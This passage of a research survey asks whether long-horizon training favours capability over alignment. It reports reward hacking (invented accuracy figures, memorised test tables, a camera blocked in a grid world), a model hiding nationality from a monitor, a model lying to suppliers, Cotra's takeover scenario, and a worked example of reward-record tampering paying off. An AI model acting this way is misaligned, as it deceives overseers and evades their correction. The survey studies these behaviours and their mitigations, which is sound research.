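In *on-policy distillation*, a student model makes an attempt and a stronger model, the teacher, scores every token in it. *Muted Distillation* (2026) gives the advantage of the token at step t as:

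A_t = log(teacher's probability of the token) − log(student's probability of the token)

If the student gave a token a probability of 20% and the teacher would have given it 60%, the advantage is about +1.10. If the teacher would have given it 5%, the advantage is about −1.39. A million-token attempt then yields a million scores instead of one, and training can use them before the outcome is known.

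The student learns from its own attempts because it has to recover from its own mistakes. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains that a student trained on the teacher's text practises in situations the teacher tends to reach rather than those the student will reach. McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that the company's method matched reinforcement learning on competition mathematics with about a tenth of the computation.

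Agreement with the teacher is still a proxy for success. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher's scores as a hidden reward and argues that researchers have to check how reliable those scores are on the student's attempts. The student may reach situations the teacher would never reach, where the teacher's scores are a poor guide. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the method works only if the two models have compatible reasoning patterns and the teacher has abilities that are new to the student. It also questions whether the method will scale to long tasks.

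Distillation needs a teacher that can already do the task. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes training separate specialists and combining their skills in one student. The teacher can also be the same model given hints, as at Cursor, or more computation, as Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted. But copying a teacher won't produce a model that can run a company well if no available model can already do so.

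### Simulators as a source of reward

Simulators can show the consequences of actions that nobody has taken. In CoreCraft, Surge AI's simulated company, an agent searches records and handles customers' problems, and a judge grades the result against an expert's rubric. Mehta and colleagues report that after one pass through the training tasks, the open model GLM 4.6 improved from 25.4% to 36.8% on new tasks in the company. On Toolathlon, an outside benchmark, it improved from 18.8% to 25.6%, and the share of tasks it solved on all three tries rose from 9.3% to 17.6%.

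These gains involve the agent's own actions, which forecasting questions leave out. But the reward covers individual support tasks, such as finding the right orders, not the company's profit over a year. A business simulation could provide a reward based on yearly profit, although the model might then learn the quirks of its simulated customers.

A developer can also train a model to act as the simulator. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains a *research world model* on records of past AI experiments to predict the results of new proposals. Rewarding a proposal then takes one call to a language model instead of a full training run. This works best where researchers have already tried many variations of the same task. Results are hardest to predict for proposals unlike anything in the records, and training will favour any of these that the world model scores too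 highly.

### Which parts of strategy each signal can reach

The table compares these signals with the four parts of strategy from the simulated companies: setting priorities, investing early, modelling rivals and revising a failing plan.

| Signal | Parts of strategy it can train | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics and judges | Priorities and investment plans whose quality an expert can see in advance | Good plans that look bad at first, and the reverse |
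| Past forecasting questions | Predicting rivals, and noticing that a plan is likely to fail | The effects of the agent's own choices |
| Citations and expert ratings | Priorities in research | Whether the idea works |
| A stronger teacher | Anything the teacher does well | Anything the teacher can't do |
| Simulators | All four parts, under the simulator's rules | Whatever the simulator gets wrong |

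Several training signals together could cover more than any one alone. For example, an agent running a business could propose three plans, forecast the results of each and choose the best, while a grader uses a rubric to check that it has considered how rivals will respond. Forecasting practice could also teach the agent to lower its confidence in a plan when sales fall short, and so abandon a bad plan sooner.

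Investing early is the hardest part to train with these signals. A rubric can require a plan to state when an investment should pay for itself, and past records can show how often similar investments did. But only a simulator or a real trial can show what happens when this particular agent spends the money, and a real trial has to run until the investment has had time to pay off.

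## What each answer implies for the argument that capabilities outrun alignment

An AI system is *aligned* to the extent that its goals match what people want from it. One of the main arguments for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous is that a system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment will. The argument has three premises:

1. The world corrects false beliefs and failed plans. A system with a wrong picture of chemistry makes wrong predictions, and training pushes it towards a better picture.
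2. Systems with different training therefore end up thinking in similar, effective ways, and these also work in situations they never met in training.
3. Nothing corrects values in the same way. A system that cares nothing for people can predict chemical reactions as well as one that does.

If all three are true, a system far outside its training will probably still be competent, but it may no longer behave well.

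In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares argues that many kinds of training lead to good reasoning because they all teach the same lessons about thinking accurately. He thinks a system's goals can vary freely, with no similar force pulling them towards the ones its developers prefer. He compares this to evolution, which selected human ancestors for leaving descendants. When humans became able to reason about that goal, they didn't adopt it, and they invented condoms. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training and its alignment fails. He isn't reassured by a model's good answers to moral questions, since it can learn what people consider right without wanting to do it.

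*Vending-Bench 2* gives a small example of the free parameter. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol made similar amounts of money, but only Sol lied to its suppliers.

Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He reasons that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, and that reward models are often much smaller and easier to train than the models they score. A system might therefore learn what people value sooner and more reliably than it learns how to achieve it. Soares could reply that a system can know people's values without sharing them. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the dispute, tries to reconcile the two positions, partly by considering how closely people supervise the system, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion.

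### The gap in the first premise

The first premise is clearly true of programming, where feedback is quick, but much weaker for long-run strategy, where credit assignment is hardest. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, cites an experiment in which agents with sparse feedback settled into safe, repetitive behaviour. So weak correction can lead systems to converge on behaviour that isn't the most effective.

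A system could still become a good strategist if skills learned on tasks with quick feedback carry over to strategy, or if developers train it on long-run outcomes or some substitute for them. Soares relies on transfer, noting that people reached the Moon without evolution first selecting generations of rocket engineers. But rocket engineers could learn from failed launches, which give quick and fairly clear feedback, and a plan for running a company over ten years doesn't provide feedback like that.

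Slow feedback also weakens Millidge's argument. A good outcome may be easy to recognise after it happens, but rating a strategy in advance takes judgment that current models often lack.

### If short skills transfer

If strategic ability develops from skills learned on short tasks, a system could become good at strategy without anyone training it for that. A developer might add more programming tasks and find that the new model can also run a company. Soares's argument is strongest in this case, because the system could gain the ability before anyone had seen how it behaves over a long period.

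Evaluators might get little warning, because pass/fail scores can hide steady improvement, as they did when models tried to reproduce the debate experiment. They could get more by measuring strategy directly and giving partial scores, as business simulations do.

It is less clear what goals such a system would pursue. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) suggests that goals learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones. "Follow instructions" is a simpler goal than "follow instructions until a certain time", so training may favour the version without a limit. Its example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. This is encouraging because the developers wanted that goal to carry over. But a model that had learned to make tests pass by any available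 means might also keep doing so when given a year and a large budget.

Training on short tasks would never have rewarded the system for deceiving people over several months or gathering resources for later use. This gives some reason for hope about the system's goals, but it doesn't test what they are.

### If competence needs long-run outcomes

If the second hypothesis is right, strategic competence comes later and the training is harder to hide. A run of month-long episodes would cost about $3 billion by the earlier estimate, and training in real businesses would involve customers and suppliers who might notice. This would give people more time to prepare, but the training could make the system's goals worse.

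Suppose an agent can spend one day gaining control of the records that determine its reward, and doing so makes each later day's work look 5% better. In a ten-day episode, tampering lowers its total from 10 days' worth of reward to 9.45. In a 100-day episode, it raises the total from 100 to 103.95. Tampering increases total reward in any episode longer than 21 days. The agent learns to tamper for the same reason it would learn to invest early in a better product, so a developer who shortens the episodes to remove the incentive to tamper also removes the incentive to invest.

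Ngo and colleagues expect models to learn goals that consistently correlate with reward, whether or not developers intended them. Many real tasks require money or other resources, so training could repeatedly reinforce acquiring them. A model might also come to care about the feedback itself, such as the number a supervisor records. Ngo and colleagues think models may develop long-term goals if trained directly on work such as scientific research or running large organisations. They also cite an experiment with text-based games in which models trained to maximise the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions.

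Planning further ahead could also protect a bad goal from correction. A model that considers only immediate results will act on the goal during training, receive a low reward, and change. But if the model plans beyond the end of training, it has a reason to behave well until then, and the high reward it earns leaves its goal in place. Ngo and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*.

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022) describes how this could end in an AI takeover. In its hypothetical scenario, a company trains a model called Alex on many difficult tasks, some requiring long-range planning, and people supply much of the reward. When they hold a false belief, Alex earns more reward by agreeing with them than by telling the truth. It learns to "play the training game", looking as good as possible to its evaluators regardless of what they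 actually want. Once many copies are doing research faster than people can follow, seizing control of the reward becomes a better strategy than pleasing the people who give it. If people catch and punish a failed attempt, Alex may learn to be more patient.

Cotra thinks AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training is enough to produce them, and companies take only the most obvious precautions. She adopts the first and third to make the risk clear, without claiming they are true. Neither her essay nor Ngo and colleagues' paper includes an experiment in which longer training episodes produced goals that outlast the task.

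### Whether longer tasks lead to more gaming

Researchers have more evidence on *reward hacking*, in which a system earns reward by exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. Most of that evidence comes from giving finished models longer tasks rather than from longer training.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models chains of up to seven data and programming tasks that contained possible shortcuts. In one task, a model had to train a classifier and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program, found that it never loaded the classifier, and submitted invented figures with an empty file. Models cheated little on chains of one or two tasks, somewhat more on chains of three or four, and much more at five, after which the rate levelled off. The fifth step was the first graded on data the model couldn't see, so the jump may have been due more to missing feedback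 than to length. Each model also attempted only five chains of each length.

Training on short tasks may be enough to cause the problem. R1-Zero, whose reinforcement learning used only short problems, took shortcuts in 13.9% of runs, while DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, did so in 0.6%. But the two models' training also differed in other ways, and Thaman treats the comparison as evidence of an association.

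Larger projects give an agent more ways to satisfy the tests without building what the user wanted. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 30 systems, from a small data parser to an operating system. The agents could run tests of individual features, and hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together. Among the worst tenth of results, the gap between scores on the visible and hidden tests grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. One agent, asked to build a compiler, instead produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

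Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. A database whose features work separately but fail together may just be badly designed. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which fits that explanation, and program size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. But further attempts to improve the programs didn't reliably close the gap, so agents may not fix such problems even with more time.

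Long sessions also give models more time to find a shortcut. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three models played ten word-guessing games in a row with the solution hidden where they could find it. They often needed several games to discover it, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Two other models never cheated. Even complicated shortcuts can use fewer tokens than honest work. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) reports some attempted exploits that took more than 30 or 40 steps, but attempted exploits used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. Models tried to cheat on 15 of the 20 tasks, but no exploit earned any reward, so a long task isn't necessarily easy to game.

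Better checks also helped in Thaman's tests, where restricting file access and checking each step more strictly cut the cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8% with almost no loss of successful work. But those tasks had correct answers that a program could recompute, and a ten-year business plan has no such answer.

Direct tests of longer training are rare. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) leaves training over many turns for future work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes reward hacking to rewards that depend only on the outcome and recommends frequent feedback on the process. But models can game frequent feedback too, as Surge AI found when it rewarded partial attempts.

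### Training on approval

Google DeepMind researchers have tested a method that removes the incentive for long-run gaming. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, reward each action for how useful an overseer expects it to be, and ignore what happens later. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises:

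reward now + expected later rewards

MONA instead favours the action that maximises:

reward now + the overseer's approval

The agent can still learn to make long-term investments, but only those whose value the overseer can see in advance. In the tampering example, the extra reward on later days no longer counts towards the decision to spend a day tampering with the records. The agent would learn to tamper only if the overseer approved of the tampering itself.

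The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its training score rose, but its code did badly on better tests that it hadn't seen. With MONA, the model had a lower training score but wrote better code.

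In another setting, the model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide from the rewritten text. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality didn't catch this. The model trained with MONA performed about as well as a model can without using nationality.

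The third setting gives the most direct evidence about horizon. An agent in a small grid world is meant to push one box into a hole, but it can earn more by blocking a camera and pushing in two. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps of later reward counted towards each action. As that number grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera. When they made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though some horizons still gave good performance without cheating. This shows that optimising over a longer horizon can cause gaming, but a toy world can't show how strong the effect is in a language model, and the two Gemini experiments had only two steps.

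MONA's protection depends on the overseer basing approval on a prediction of how good an action will be. When the researchers based approval on the decisions a frozen model made from each summary, the hidden nationality signals returned. MONA also can't stop an agent from cheating in a single step, or from manipulating the overseer into approving a bad action.

MONA's drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to leading Go players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can usually detect and fix reward hacking in them.

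The overseer's quality may also matter a lot. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the grid world's perfect overseer with one that had to learn what to approve. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Too little training probably caused much of that drop, since Heath's runs had at most 3,072 steps and the original had about a million.

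If overseers can recognise good strategies in advance, MONA may only slightly reduce a system's capability in long-run strategy. But if a system can learn strategy only from long-run outcomes, MONA removes the feedback that system needs, and a company that uses MONA could fall behind one that doesn't.

### If substitute signals are enough

MONA's approval is a substitute signal, like a rubric or an AI judge. If such signals can teach strategy, a system's skills and values would come from the same judges and share their errors. For example, if a judge overrates confident business plans, a model trained on its ratings learns both to make overconfident plans, a flaw in its skill, and to express more confidence than it has, a flaw in its honesty.

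These flaws have different consequences after training. An overconfident plan eventually loses money, which gives its owner a reason to fix the planning, but overstated confidence may keep winning approval for new plans. So the third premise can still hold even if judges trained skills and values equally well.

This hypothesis has one advantage for safety, because a developer who can judge a strategy before its results arrive can often also judge the conduct it involves. The developer can then withhold reward from a profitable plan that requires lying to suppliers. A reward based only on the year's profit would reinforce that plan unless someone discovered the lie.

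### Whether feedback shapes values

The strongest reply to the whole argument is that developers also try to shape a model's values. The feedback that makes a model useful also penalises lying and harmful actions, so it may shape the model's aims as well as its capabilities.

Thaman's results give this reply some support. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of tasks, more than any other model tested, and took no shortcuts on the standard versions. On harder versions its shortcut rate was 1.2%, compared with 22.3% for R1-Zero. Thaman attributes the low rates in such models to broader training for safety and helpfulness. A capable agent evidently doesn't have to cheat, though the small rise on harder tasks, seen in all 13 models, suggests that models are more likely to cheat when honest work becomes difficult.

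These tests measure behaviour, and a model playing Cotra's training game would also behave well whenever it expected someone to check. In a related objection, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that although training's preference for simple solutions helps intelligent behaviour carry over to new situations, it helps good values much less. The model may understand perfectly well what its supervisors want.

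OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to instil values more deeply by training a model on documents meant to make it more aligned. The documents affected its behaviour in situations similar to the training, but the effect weakened as situations became less similar. On more realistic tests of conversation and agent work, training on aligned documents gave about the same scores as training on misaligned ones. This counts against relying on such documents, but it provides little evidence about feedback on a model's own actions.

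A better test of the reply would give a model feedback on its honesty only in short tasks, then have it run a simulated company for a year with many profitable chances to lie. Researchers could then compare how much of its honesty and how much of its skill carried over.
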